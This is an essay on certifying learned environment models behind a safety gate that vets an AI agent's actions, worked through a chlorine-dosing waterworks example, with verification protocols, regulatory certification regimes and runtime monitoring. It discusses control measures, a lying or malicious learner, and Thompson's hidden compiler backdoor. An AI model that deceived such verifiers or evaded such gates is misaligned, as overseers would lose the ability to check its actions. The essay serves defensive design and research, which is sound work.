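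Andrew Dickson made a longer version of the argument in 2024. Proofs are about symbols, so they hold for the physical world only to the extent that some model of it is accurate, and he expects the models to stay too rough for proofs about the AI threats that worry people most. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of living matter covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a simulation with perfect rules would need data about the starting state, which are also hard to get. Google's researchers needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that a particular machine was built to that design.

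Dickson's main example is the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from roughly 50% to roughly 40%, a worthwhile improvement, but the proof would still not cover most of the risk.

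The human body example requires a more extensive model than a gate usually needs. A DNA synthesiser that is blocked from making a fixed list of pathogens needs a model of the machine and the list, but no simulated patients. It would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list, so Dickson's objection still applies to the broader promise that a machine will never make anything harmful.

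### Two replies

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered Dickson that engineers don't have to verify whatever system they happen to have. They can design a system so that its safety is provable. They can also prove limits on what it will do without simulating it. His example is a weight on an ideal spring. With mass m, speed v, stiffness s and distance x from the resting point, the energy

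E = ½mv² + ½sx²

never changes. The speed term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/s), however long the weight swings. Omohundro adds that the known laws of physics already predict everything that happens at everyday energies, so the rules themselves are not missing.

At the waterworks, this reply works for one of the two limits, the ceiling of 4 mg/L. Chlorine doesn't appear from nowhere, so a batch that starts at 3 mg/L stays below the ceiling if nobody adds more, whatever the river carried. Proving this requires no records. But the floor depends on the decay rate k, which nobody can deduce from physics alone. Other critics made the same point to Omohundro in general terms, arguing that engineers derive usable laws from fundamental ones through approximations they choose with the help of experiments.

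Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the objection applies to every way of making AI safe, because any strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false. A model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to the suggestion of threat modelling. An engineer who lists what could go wrong at a waterworks is also using a model of it, but nobody else can check that model because it is in the engineer's head.

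The reply is much weaker for a model that nobody can read. Anyone who looks at the formula d × exp(−kt), with k between 0.05 and 0.10, can see its assumption. A neural network with a million weights depends on assumptions too, but a chemist can't find them by looking at the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but the town would still have to recognise an accurate model when offered one.

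Moving trust into explicit assumptions can improve safety. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers still make assumptions about steel, soil and wind, but they can now test many of them before a bridge opens.

### Trusting a process and checking its product

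Moving trust can help or hurt, depending on where it goes. The chance that something in the trusted base is wrong is at most the sum of the chances for its separate parts. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that the chemists' hand-written model contains a dangerous mistake. The town replaces it with a learned model, which has a 4% chance of a dangerous fault from the data and a 3% chance of one from the training software. The upper bound is now 7%. If a fresh test would catch nine in ten of those faults, and there is a 1% chance that the test itself is worthless, the bound falls to 0.7% + 1%, or 1.7%. That is below the original 5%, so the town is better off even though trust has moved twice. Assessing the objection that trust has "only moved" requires a comparison of this kind.

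Computer scientists have had this argument about compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler with two hidden tricks. It adds a secret password when it translates the login program, and it adds both tricks to the result when it translates a clean copy of the compiler. Reading the source code of either program reveals nothing wrong, and recompiling everything doesn't remove the tricks. To trust the login program, a user has to trust the compiler, then the compiler that produced that compiler, and so on back. A similar chain forms when one language model generates training data for the next.

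One way to deal with an untrusted compiler is to prove that it compiles correctly. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code allows. Users still have to trust the proof checker, the formal definitions of the two languages, and the parts of the compiler that the proof doesn't cover. The earlier study of CompCert found that the compiler's known problems come from the specification and the unverified parts. The proof shifted trust to those places and reduced the amount of code that could contain a translation error.

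The alternative, called translation validation, is to have a separate checker compare each translated program with its source and reject the translation unless it can confirm that the two do the same thing. The check works however complicated the compiler is, and even if the compiler is malicious. CompCert uses this method for the step that chooses which variables to keep in the processor's registers. An unproven program produces an assignment, and a proven checker accepts or rejects it. The gate in front of the AI agent has the same structure.

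A proof about the learning algorithm and a record of the training run are both evidence about how a learned model was produced. Neither would reveal a sensor that reads low. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that a model may perform badly even when the data and the training run are flawless.

Checking the product avoids those problems, but it is harder for a learned model than for a compiler's output. A compiler's checker has both the source program and the translation in memory, so it can compare them completely. A certifier has the learned model in memory but must compare it with the river, which it can only sample. It can therefore estimate a failure rate with a confidence level, but it cannot prove that the model and the river are equivalent.

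### What a proof about a learner takes for granted

In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019) used Lean, a proof-checking program, to verify a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for one of the simplest learners, which has to find a cut-off on a single scale.

In a waterworks version, suppose a dose of 1 mg/L keeps the water above the floor up to some unknown temperature and fails above it. The learner looks at past batches that received this dose and sets its cut-off at the highest temperature at which a batch was fine. The theorem says that if the number of past batches n satisfies

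n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule misjudges at most a share ε of future batches. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, n has to be at least 2,994. That is almost exactly the 3,000 clean trials of a held-out test, because both calculations ask how many independent draws it takes to be fairly sure of hitting a rare event at least once. What the proof saves is the separate test. The training data alone support the guarantee.

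The theorem makes two assumptions about the river. Past batches must be independent draws from the same conditions as future ones, and a true cut-off must exist. The second matters far more for safety. If there is a true cut-off, every good past batch was at or below it, so the learned cut-off can't be too high. The rule may turn away good batches, but it will never pass a bad one, even in a summer hotter than any on record. If mud matters as well as temperature, there is no true cut-off and the theorem doesn't apply. One clean, warm batch can then raise the learned cut-off to 20 °C, and the gate will pass a muddy batch at 15 °C that fails.

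Machine-checking does remove some risk. Tassarotti and colleagues found that three standard textbooks either give an incorrect proof of the corresponding result or leave out the hardest step. The faulty argument relies on a range of values with a probability of exactly ε, which may not exist. For example, if the only possible values are 0 and 1, each with probability one half, no range has probability 0.25. The result is true and the proofs are easy to repair, so this was a small risk compared with the assumption about mud.

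More powerful learners need stronger assumptions. LeJEPA trains a neural network to summarise its observations, such as video frames, as a list of numbers. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that under certain conditions the best possible summary recovers the hidden variables that generated the observations, apart from a rotation that mixes them. The hidden variables must be independent and follow bell curves, and each must change through a steady process with added random noise. Lean has checked the proofs, with some standard background results taken as axioms.

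The river doesn't meet these conditions. Storms bring mud and high flow together, so the two aren't independent, and winter temperatures don't have the same distribution as summer ones. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet their other conditions, the guarantee holds only for bell curves. Their theorem for imperfect training, in which the error grows gradually, still assumes the same ideal world. They describe results of this kind as joint statements about the world and the learner. A proof checker can handle the part about the learner, but someone has to vouch for the part about the world, and also work out which mixture of the network's numbers stands for chlorine before a safety specification can refer to it.

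### Checking a model from a learner nobody trusts

Goldwasser and colleagues address how much data a certifier needs to check the learned model itself. Their verifier has a few trustworthy samples and faces a learner that may lie and has unlimited computing power.

Checking a model is easiest against a fixed standard, such as "wrong on at most 1% of batches". By the 3/N rule, 300 trials without an error are enough, however complicated the model is. Learning the model takes a number of samples proportional to d/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of possible models is. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 100,000 samples. A town without the resources to train the model can therefore still check it.

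Checking that a model is close to the best in its family is harder. A model with a 15% error rate may be excellent for a difficult problem or poor for an easy one, so the verifier has to find out how well the other models would have done. Sometimes the learner can supply a short proof. Suppose that 3% of all batches were colder than 8 °C and failed, while another 3% were warmer than 12 °C and were fine. A rule that predicts failure above some temperature must get one of these groups completely wrong. If it correctly predicts failure for even one of the cold batches, it must also predict failure for all the warm ones. So no rule based on temperature alone can have an error rate below 3%. The town can confirm the two percentages with a modest sample and then knows that its model needs another variable.

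For one family of models built from d such cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the verifier needs only about √d samples, while a learner needs about d. For another family, they prove that checking takes about as many samples as learning, so a verifier does not always need fewer samples than a learner.

A gate is usually in the easy case, because the certifier only needs to know whether this model is good enough for dosing water. It is harder to know whether a better model exists, and that question comes up when every model fails and the town has to decide whether to pay for another attempt.

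In another of their protocols, the verifier has only a random collection of past results, but it can ask the learner to run any experiment. The verifier designs its requests so that it already knows some of the answers, and the learner can't tell which. If the learner falsifies 10% of its answers at random, 30 of these checks have a 96% chance of exposing it.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a scheme that needs no conversation between the company and the user. Many learning methods query the data repeatedly, for example to find how a small change in one weight would affect the average error, and each query depends on the earlier answers. This makes it easy to overfit, and for k queries the best methods need an amount of data roughly proportional to √k. The company publishes its model and all the answers it received. A user can then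 replay the method and see all k queries in advance, so they can check every answer with a single fresh sample.

By a standard bound, checking one average of values between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 samples. Checking 10,000 such averages at once takes about 2,580, which is less than one winter of hourly batches. If the answers hold up on the town's own data, the model is as valid for the town as if the town had run the learning method itself on a large dataset. This guarantee holds even if the company trained on a different river or lied about its records. However, the town has to repeat much of the computation, and the strongest version of the guarantee covers only methods that make no random choices. "Valid" means only that the model meets the standard the learning method guarantees, which may be too low for a gate.

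### What the certifier cannot delegate

All these methods still require the certifier to have some samples of its own. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) separate the work of collecting a sample from the work of evaluating it. Suppose a company states how often its model correctly predicts, from upstream sensors, whether the river will be muddy. The town fills 400 jars with river water on different days. The company's laboratory analyses all of them and reports for each jar whether the model was right, and the town re-analyses 60 chosen at random. If the reported success rate is off by 5 percentage points, at least 5% of the jar results must be false, and the town's 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

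The town saved 340 analyses but still had to fill 400 jars. Couteau and colleagues prove that no help from the company can reduce the number of jars by much. To measure a rate to within g, the verifier needs fresh samples in proportion to 1/g², unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a simulator can generate the samples, the number falls to about 1/g, but the test then measures the simulated river rather than the real one.

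Some facts about the data themselves also take fewer trusted samples to check than others. Suppose there are k = 10,000 combinations of dose, temperature and flow. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that a company can show its data are far from evenly spread over the combinations using a fixed number of trusted samples, however large k is. A guessing game shows why this is plausible. The certifier secretly picks either a real record or a combination drawn evenly at random and asks the company which it was. The company will usually guess right if its data are very uneven, but can do no better than chance if they are even.

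To certify the opposite claim, that the data are evenly spread, the certifier needs at least about √k trusted samples, or about 100 here, even with several companies helping. Unfortunately, this is usually the claim a certifier wants to establish. Showing that data differ takes fewer trusted samples, which is useful for assessing agreement between models, since two companies can readily show that they trained on very different data.

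### Two rivals and a single measurement

A certifier can check far fewer true outcomes if it hears from two companies that want to expose each other. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) assumes that at least one of the companies is honest, though the certifier doesn't know which. The certifier has to pick the better of two models. With high probability, it picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better one's, and it looks up the true outcome of only one case. With a single company, it would have to look up almost every case to do as well.

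Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe a batch, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, kinds of batch, all equally common. Each model predicts whether a kind of batch is safe. Where the models agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements matter, and in each of those exactly one model is right. If they disagree on just 100 kinds, a random batch has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. The certifier needs the companies to find the disagreements, and has to make sure they haven't left any out:

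1. One company states how many disagreements there are in total and in each half of the list of kinds.
2. Its rival points to a half where the count is false, if there is one.
3. The company splits that half and gives counts for the two quarters, and so on. If a total is false, the count for at least one of its halves must be false too.
4. After 20 splits, a false count has become a false claim about one kind of batch, and the certifier can check it by running both models.

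With honest counts, the certifier can draw disagreements at random by picking a number from 1 to 100 and asking for the disagreement at that place in the list. It draws a sample whose size grows as 1/ε² and asks both companies for the true outcomes. If their answers differ anywhere, it measures one disputed case itself and accepts the answers of the company that was right. Then it picks the model with fewer errors.

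The protocol has serious limits. The certifier must know how common each kind of batch is, and nobody knows that for river water. Canetti and colleagues prove that a verifier with only samples of the conditions must look up more true outcomes to get more accuracy. The companies' work can also double with every extra feature, so 60 features would mean about 10¹⁸ kinds of batch. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with this kind of guarantee avoids such growth, assuming that certain well-known problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe. Special cases, such as models that depend on only a few known features, can avoid it. For errors that vary in size, the factor rises from 1 + ε to 3 + ε. The certifier must also be able to look up the same true outcome again, but the town can't dose the same batch twice.

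Above all, the protocol only ranks the models. It would choose a model that is wrong on 20% of batches over one that is wrong on 30%, but neither is accurate enough for a gate. Ranking would help if one model already had a certificate. Suppose the town knows that its current model is wrong on at most 1 batch in 1,000. If the protocol compares it with a new model at ε = 0.1, the model it chooses is wrong on at most 1.1 batches in 1,000. Refereed learning could therefore pass a certificate on to a new model, but somebody would have to certify the first model by other means.

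### What each source leaves in the trusted base

The table leaves out the proof checker, the pump, the chlorine limits and the default dose, which every version of the waterworks has to trust.

| Reason to trust the model | What the certifier need not trust | What stays in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists wrote it by hand | Any learning software | The chemists' knowledge, the measurements behind their constants, and the range of conditions they chose |
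| Human review of a learned model | The learner and the company, so far as reviewers can judge the result by itself | The reviewers' ability to notice errors and omissions, and the science they compare it with |
| Agreement among learners | Any one learner | That at least one credible model rates each danger high enough, and any data or sensors they share |
| Held-out testing | The learner, its data and the inner workings of the model | The test's samples and instruments, and the assumption that conditions and actions in use resemble those tested |
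| Provenance | The company's word about what it did | The sensors, the recording system or the cryptography, and the assumption that this procedure with these data gives a good model |

Provenance on its own makes the trusted base larger than it is for a hand-written model. The town now relies on the full training procedure and the system that records it, and has no direct evidence that the predictions are right. Held-out testing can shrink the base a great deal, because the town can trust a few thousand measurements by its own staff instead of everything the company did. But this holds only for failure rates high enough for the test to detect and for actions like those in the test. Agreement between models could shrink the base or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how often the models are wrong at the same time. With human review, the base is close to that of a hand-written model,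 except that the reviewers also have to catch mistakes they would never have made themselves.

The hand-written model is less reliable than the sceptics' argument suggests. The chemists would also have to get k from past measurements, and the Fonseca study showed that people write false assumptions into verified systems even when no machine learning is involved.

The agent's behaviour, like the learned model, comes from data, and without a gate the town would have to trust the agent's training for every action it might take. The model has the narrower task of predicting how much chlorine will be left, and engineers can check that prediction against a measurement. Moving the trusted base from the agent to the model is therefore often an improvement, even when the base doesn't shrink.

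### The premise that remains

Every row of the table still contains a step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying this step the problem of induction, and learning theory has its own version, the no-free-lunch theorem. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) lists the theorem among the learning theory results that already have machine-checked proofs.

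Suppose the plant has never tried ten conditions, each of which is either safe or unsafe. The records are consistent with all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways the river could be, and any given condition is safe in 512 of them. So whatever a learner predicts, its predictions will be correct for half of the untried conditions on average over all the possibilities. It can do better only if some possibilities are more likely than others, for example because neighbouring temperatures tend to behave alike. That belief doesn't follow from the records, and a chemist's model depends on it just as much as a neural network does.

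The sceptics are therefore right that some premise about the world always remains, but some premises are less doubtful than others. The proof for the ceiling assumes that chlorine doesn't appear from nowhere, a regularity that chemists have tested for centuries. A winter certificate assumes that next January will be like the last few, which is usually true. A gate that uses the same certificate in August assumes that August is like January, which any chemist would reject. A certifier can replace a weak premise with a better-supported one, or narrow the model's use until the premise is easy to believe.

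### An experiment with planted faults

The dispute over whether learning only moves trust is partly about measurable quantities. Researchers could build a pilot waterworks and give several groups the same budget. One group would write the environment model by hand, others would certify a learned model, each using one of the four methods, and one would follow Hatfield-Dodds's recommendation and spend all its time on threat modelling, with no formal model.

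An independent team would plant faults in the materials the groups receive. It might make a sensor read low, remove the hot weeks from the records, tamper with a training run or put a false constant in a handbook. It would also give the groups some batches of muddy water without warning. The researchers would then have the same AI agent propose doses, and count how many unsafe doses each group's safeguards let through and how often they blocked safe ones.

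If the learned models let through about as many unsafe doses as the hand-written one, but because of faults in the data instead of the formula, then learning would only have moved the trust. If a learned model with a fresh test let through far fewer, the trusted base would have shrunk in the sense that matters to the town. If the threat modellers did best, Hatfield-Dodds would be right that the effort belongs elsewhere. The result would apply only to waterworks and to the kinds of fault the team thought of planting. The sceptics' doubts about incomplete models are much harder to test for an economy or an ecosystem.

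## Who signs the certificate and when it lapses

An experiment with planted faults could show which kinds of evidence catch the most errors, but not whether the evidence for a particular model is enough. If a model has predicted 3,000 winter batches without an error, someone still has to judge whether the town can tolerate a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000, and whether those batches are representative of future winters. Whoever makes these judgements signs the certificate and should also state when it lapses.

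### Five possible signatories

The company that built the model knows it best. It already has the training data, the failed versions and the engineers who can explain an odd prediction, so it needs no special access. But the company gets paid only if somebody accepts the model. If the prediction for batch 2,900 is wrong and the company reports it honestly, it has to repair the model and test for another 125 days, because the count restarts from zero. Its engineers would be tempted to decide that the sensor was faulty that day.

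An outside laboratory doesn't lose a winter's work if it reports the error. But it may want another contract from whoever pays it, so the town should hire it. To do much more than read the company's report, the laboratory needs the exact model file, the training records, test data the company has never seen, and permission to run its own tests.

The laboratory's signature is almost worthless if the laboratory only reads the company's report. Suppose the company and the laboratory each pass 20% of dangerous models and reject 10% of good ones. If both have to sign and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of dangerous models get through, though 19% of good ones are rejected. A laboratory that only reads the report will probably miss whatever the company missed, so the share of dangerous models that get through rises back towards 20%.

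A regulator can refuse a model regardless of the contract. It also receives reports from many plants, so a fault in one town can lead it to stop the same model in another. But officials are more likely to be blamed for unsafe water than for wasted chlorine, so they may reject models that would be safer than current practice. Regulators need the legal power to inspect the model and the plant, and staff who can understand the findings.

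The plant's own staff know about the storm mud and the spare intake. But a waterworks operator bears only part of the loss if the model is wrong, because the plant saves chlorine and the residents drink the water. This weakens the usual argument for letting the operator sign, which is that it bears the loss. The operator also needs to see the company's model and records, which the company may want to keep secret.

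The last candidate is a script with thresholds fixed in advance. It applies the same standard to every model and can test a retrained version within minutes. The conflict of interest then lies with whoever sets the thresholds. The script needs test data that nobody has trained on, and it can't detect the omission if both the model and the test leave out mud. It is better suited to withdrawing certificates than to granting them, because wrongly withdrawing one wastes some of the town's chlorine, while wrongly granting one may lead people to drink unsafe water.

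### Defence: the testers accredit

The US armed forces use simulations where live tests would be too dangerous or too large. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), a model that supports a decision needs *accreditation*, an official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

Under *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), the department's manual for operational and live-fire tests, the manager of a model develops and validates it. The programme manager, who runs the project to acquire the weapon, provides the money, the schedule and the test data. The operational test agency accredits the model for operational tests. It sets the criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty is acceptable, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

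Several of the manual's rules would suit a waterworks. Nobody may validate a model with data used to create, fit or train it, and the agency may not accredit it outside the conditions in which it passed. Where live data are missing, experts can sometimes extrapolate from physical law, but they must quantify the uncertainty. Reports must include estimates of systematic errors, such as those from a sensor that always reads low, because more samples don't reduce them. When several accredited models use one another's outputs, someone has to check that their assumptions are consistent.

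The manual also requires the testers to work with the programme manager on contracts that give the government access to the contractor's models, results and experts. The town could put the same terms in its contract for the model while it can still choose another company.

The separation of roles has gaps. Each military service has the final say on whether shared models represent its own forces accurately, although the Defense Intelligence Agency decides for foreign forces. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can also waive the requirement to accredit a model before its official runs. The rules may soon change, because the department agreed to a recommendation from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, to revise its testing policies to make more use of digital twins (detailed computer models of particular systems). The revisions are due by the end of 2026.

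### Medical devices: the manufacturer argues its case

The main credibility standard for models of medical devices is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. The US regulator, the FDA, built on that standard in its 2023 final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*.

Pras Pathmanathan of the FDA explained the method in a 2024 agency webinar. The manufacturer first states the question the model will help answer, such as whether a metal implant will crack under the worst expected load. It then states the *context of use*, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. Next it assesses the model risk, which combines how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Higher risk calls for more rigorous evidence,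 such as tests on many samples instead of one.

A wrong dose at the waterworks is equally harmful whatever safeguards the plant has. But if a sensor at the tank's outlet triggers a top-up, less depends on the model, so the certifier can accept weaker evidence for it. The town can therefore buy either more evidence or a better backup.

The manufacturer also writes the argument that its evidence is adequate, and it can get the FDA's feedback on its plan before doing the work. This means the FDA doesn't have to build the whole case itself, but it relies on the manufacturer to mention anything that might count against the model. The rules on what manufacturers must disclose are therefore very important.

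The guidance covers models based on physical principles and, according to the FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*, does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. The formula d × exp(−kt), with k fitted to measurements, is close to the kind of model the guidance was written for, but a neural network that predicts chlorine is not covered.

For drugs, the FDA has drafted rules that cover learned models. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) uses the first steps of V&V 40 and adds questions about training. Companies should describe where the data came from, how they trained the model, whether they started from someone else's pre-trained network, and how they kept the test data separate. If the company or the FDA finds the evidence too weak, the company can collect more, add safeguards, rely less on the model,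 change it, or drop the proposed use.

These rules are still developing. In June 2026, Pathmanathan's list *Resources* showed that the drug guidance was still a draft and V&V 40 still the 2018 edition. The main addition is ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), which applies the standard to part of an artificial knee. An ASME subcommittee is also working on a framework for learned models. According to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, one difficulty is making a single framework fit many different uses. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a possible approach to devices that use generative AI. The devices would undergo competence tests loosely based on how physicians train, followed by monitoring in use.

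The National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports that an FDA database of alternatives to animal testing includes a warning that a method's appearance in one review does not mean the FDA approves it in general. Likewise, a second town should not accept an environment model just because the first town did.

### Aviation: requirements on the data and the training

Aviation regulators want evidence about how developers produced a model as well as how it performs, an approach known as *learning assurance*. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects developers to control how they collect, select and label data, and to check that the data are representative. It also expects testing, monitoring and version control within a declared operational domain.

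At the waterworks, such a requirement would reveal the missing hot weeks before anyone spent a winter testing the model. But it could exclude a good model whose developers kept poor records. That risk is easier to accept in aviation because aircraft makers start keeping records years before a design is approved, whereas a town may have only old sensor logs.

The details are unfinished. Airbus Protect and two partners spent two years on a research project for EASA to find concrete ways of showing compliance. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing the industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from that month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication,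 but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027.

EASA is also writing binding rules. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, describes a general framework. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply that framework to particular areas of aviation. Until the standard and the rules are final, an aircraft maker can't be sure what evidence will be enough to certify a learned component.

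### Records of the certificate and of each dose

The proposal closest to the waterworks case is Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (July 2026), which adds learned environment models to an existing set of principles for overseeing AI. It responds to a brief in which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI argued that rules about what AI systems generate and what they may do don't fully cover the models they use to represent the world.

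The proposal requires whoever deploys a system to validate its learned environment for the intended use before trusting the system. An error in a shared model can spread unnoticed to everything trained or certified with it, so validation can't wait for a failure. The duty depends on the use, not the type of model. It applies, for example, when a model's inferences move physical equipment or inform a safety decision, such as whether a gate should allow an agent's action.

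The system must also keep a time-stamped record of what it perceived, what state it inferred and what it did, along with the model and simulator versions, any safety-layer decisions and any human intervention. An entry at the waterworks might show that at 14:00 the water was 6 °C, version 7 of the model predicted at least 0.37 mg/L after ten hours, the gate passed a dose of 1 mg/L, and nobody intervened. If that batch later proved unsafe, investigators could find every other dose that relied on version 7.

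The certificate needs its own record. The Department of Defense requires one that lists the model's version, intended use, the criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the known limitations, and who made the decision. With both records, an investigator can tell whether the certifier approved a bad model or the plant used a good one outside its limits.

The Stanford proposal ends with a list of unanswered questions, including who approved the evidence and who can stop deployment. It considers a rigid regime premature while the science is incomplete. That is reasonable for a general framework, but a waterworks needs a named person responsible on every night shift. Given the consequences of the two kinds of mistake, the town could require both the outside laboratory and the regulator to sign before it admits a model, but allow either signatory, the operator on duty or a script to suspend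 it.

### When a certificate should end

Retraining should end a certificate, because a new version may get something wrong that the old one got right. If the certificate contains a fingerprint of the model file, the gate can check the file in use against it and reject any file that doesn't match. In her thesis for Safeguarded AI, Ammann raises the related problem that a regulator who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question and not another.

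Under the FDA's draft for drugs, the amount of retesting after a change to a model depends on the effect of the change, and a company can agree with the FDA in advance on changes it may make without asking first. The certifier of the waterworks model could likewise approve in advance any new version that widens the range of k. If a new version widens the range from 0.05–0.10 to 0.05–0.12, any dose that is provably safe for the wider range is also safe for the old one, so the new version can only make the gate stricter. A version that narrows the range would need new evidence.

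For larger changes, the plant can keep the old version in control of the gate while the new one only makes predictions. After 3,000 clean batches, the certifier can consider the new version. This avoids months on the default dose, but the test covers only doses that the old version allowed.

A certificate should also end when conditions leave the range in which the model passed. Plant operators know about many of these changes beforehand, such as the end of March, a new pump or a different planner. The certificate can list them, and the gate can check the date and the valve positions before each dose. A fixed end date protects against changes that nobody notices, such as a river getting muddier over several years. Renewal should require recent measurements.

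A certificate should lapse when observations contradict the model. Ammann's programme includes work on monitoring that compares incoming observations with the environment model and reports anomalies that could matter for safety.

### ModelPlex: deriving the check from the model

Such a check might test the wrong thing if a programmer writes it by hand. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex derives the check from the model used in the safety proof. According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), these checks cover both the controller's decisions and whether the real system still behaves as the model allows.

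Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, start from a proven statement of the form

A → [α*] S.

α models one step of both the controller and the physics, and α* means any number of steps. The statement means that if condition A holds at the start, S holds after every run the model allows. At the waterworks, A could be that the gate has allowed the dose, α could be one hour in the tank, and S could be that the chlorine is within its limits. The water leaves the tank after ten hours, and the model allows no further steps after that.

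The check tests whether the model allows at least one run of α from one measurement, x, to the next, x⁺. ModelPlex uses a series of proof steps to turn this test into arithmetic that a computer can evaluate while the system runs. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the safety result applies to the real system as long as its measurements pass the check.

The same reasoning works by hand for the chlorine model. Suppose a sensor measures concentration c and, t hours later, c⁺. The model allows this if some k between 0.05 and 0.10 satisfies c⁺ = c × exp(−kt). A larger k leaves less chlorine, so the check is

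c × exp(−0.10t) ≤ c⁺ ≤ c × exp(−0.05t).

A batch that starts at 1 mg/L must measure between 0.905 and 0.951 after one hour.

Real sensors are slightly off, and the 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to account for this. If each reading can be wrong by ±0.02 mg/L, the check has to allow for error in both readings, and the range after one hour widens to about 0.87–0.99. The wider range prevents false alarms but lets some bad batches through. For example, with k at 0.11, the original gate's smallest dose of 0.54 mg/L falls below the floor, yet accurate readings would pass the wider check every hour.

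The gate has to make up for the less precise check. If it requires at least 0.70 mg/L, the first reading is at least 0.68. To pass after ten hours, the last reading must be at least (0.68 − 0.02) × exp(−1) − 0.02, or about 0.22. The true concentration can be at most 0.02 lower than the reading, so every batch that passes is at or above the floor when it leaves the tank. The gate's requirement includes an extra 0.16 mg/L to allow for sensor error.

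The check would still miss the sensor that reads 20% low, because the ratio between its readings fits the model.

### After a change of water source

In January, ice blocks the river intake and the plant switches to a reservoir, where k is 0.20. The certificate covers only river water, so it should lapse when the reservoir valve opens, before the first dose. The gate then uses its default dose of 2 mg/L, which leaves 0.27 mg/L after ten hours.

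The plant should also check the default before the switch, because it is safe only for k up to about 0.23. If the chemists can say only that the reservoir's k is below 0.25, the plant should raise the default to 3 mg/L, which leaves at least 0.24 mg/L.

Now suppose the valve's position sensor is broken, so the gate gets no signal of the switch. It passes a dose of 1 mg/L. An hour later the chlorine is at 0.82 mg/L, below the check's minimum of 0.87, which already allows for sensor error. Without a response, the batch would reach the town at 0.14 mg/L.

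The gate should first deal with the batch in the tank. It can no longer rely on the winter model, so it uses the chemists' weaker claim that k is at most 0.25. To stay above 0.2 mg/L for nine more hours, the batch needs 0.2 × exp(2.25), or about 1.90 mg/L. The plant adds 1.1 mg/L, and the water arrives at about 0.32. If the check runs before each new dose, no other batch has received too little chlorine.

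The gate then suspends the certificate, uses the default for new batches and alerts the operator. If a second instrument shows that the reading was wrong, the operator can restore the certificate. If the water has changed, the certificate stays invalid for as long as the plant uses the reservoir.

Suspending the model's certificate after a single failed check is practical here. A model that is wrong on 1 batch in 1,000 would be suspended three or four times in a winter of 3,600 batches. At the same error rate, a system that makes a decision every second would be suspended about 86 times a day. Its designers would probably have to wait for several failures before suspending the certificate, while still using the fallback after each one.

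This response works because chlorine decays over hours and the plant can add more. An aircraft may have only a fraction of a second to respond, so a check that compares measurements after the event could come too late. An aircraft's gate would have to keep enough margin before each action for the fallback to work even if the model is wrong.

The reservoir needs its own certificate. The proof for the ceiling still holds, but the old range for the decay rate k can't be used here. The chemists can measure decay in beakers of reservoir water and sign a short-term certificate for k up to 0.25. Under that certificate, the gate passes doses from 2.44 to 4 mg/L. A narrower range would save chlorine but needs a longer test.

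When the ice melts and the plant returns to the river, the old certificate can take effect again if it has not expired and the model file is unchanged. The first few batches will mix river and reservoir water, which neither certificate covers, so the plant should stay on the default until the mixture has cleared.
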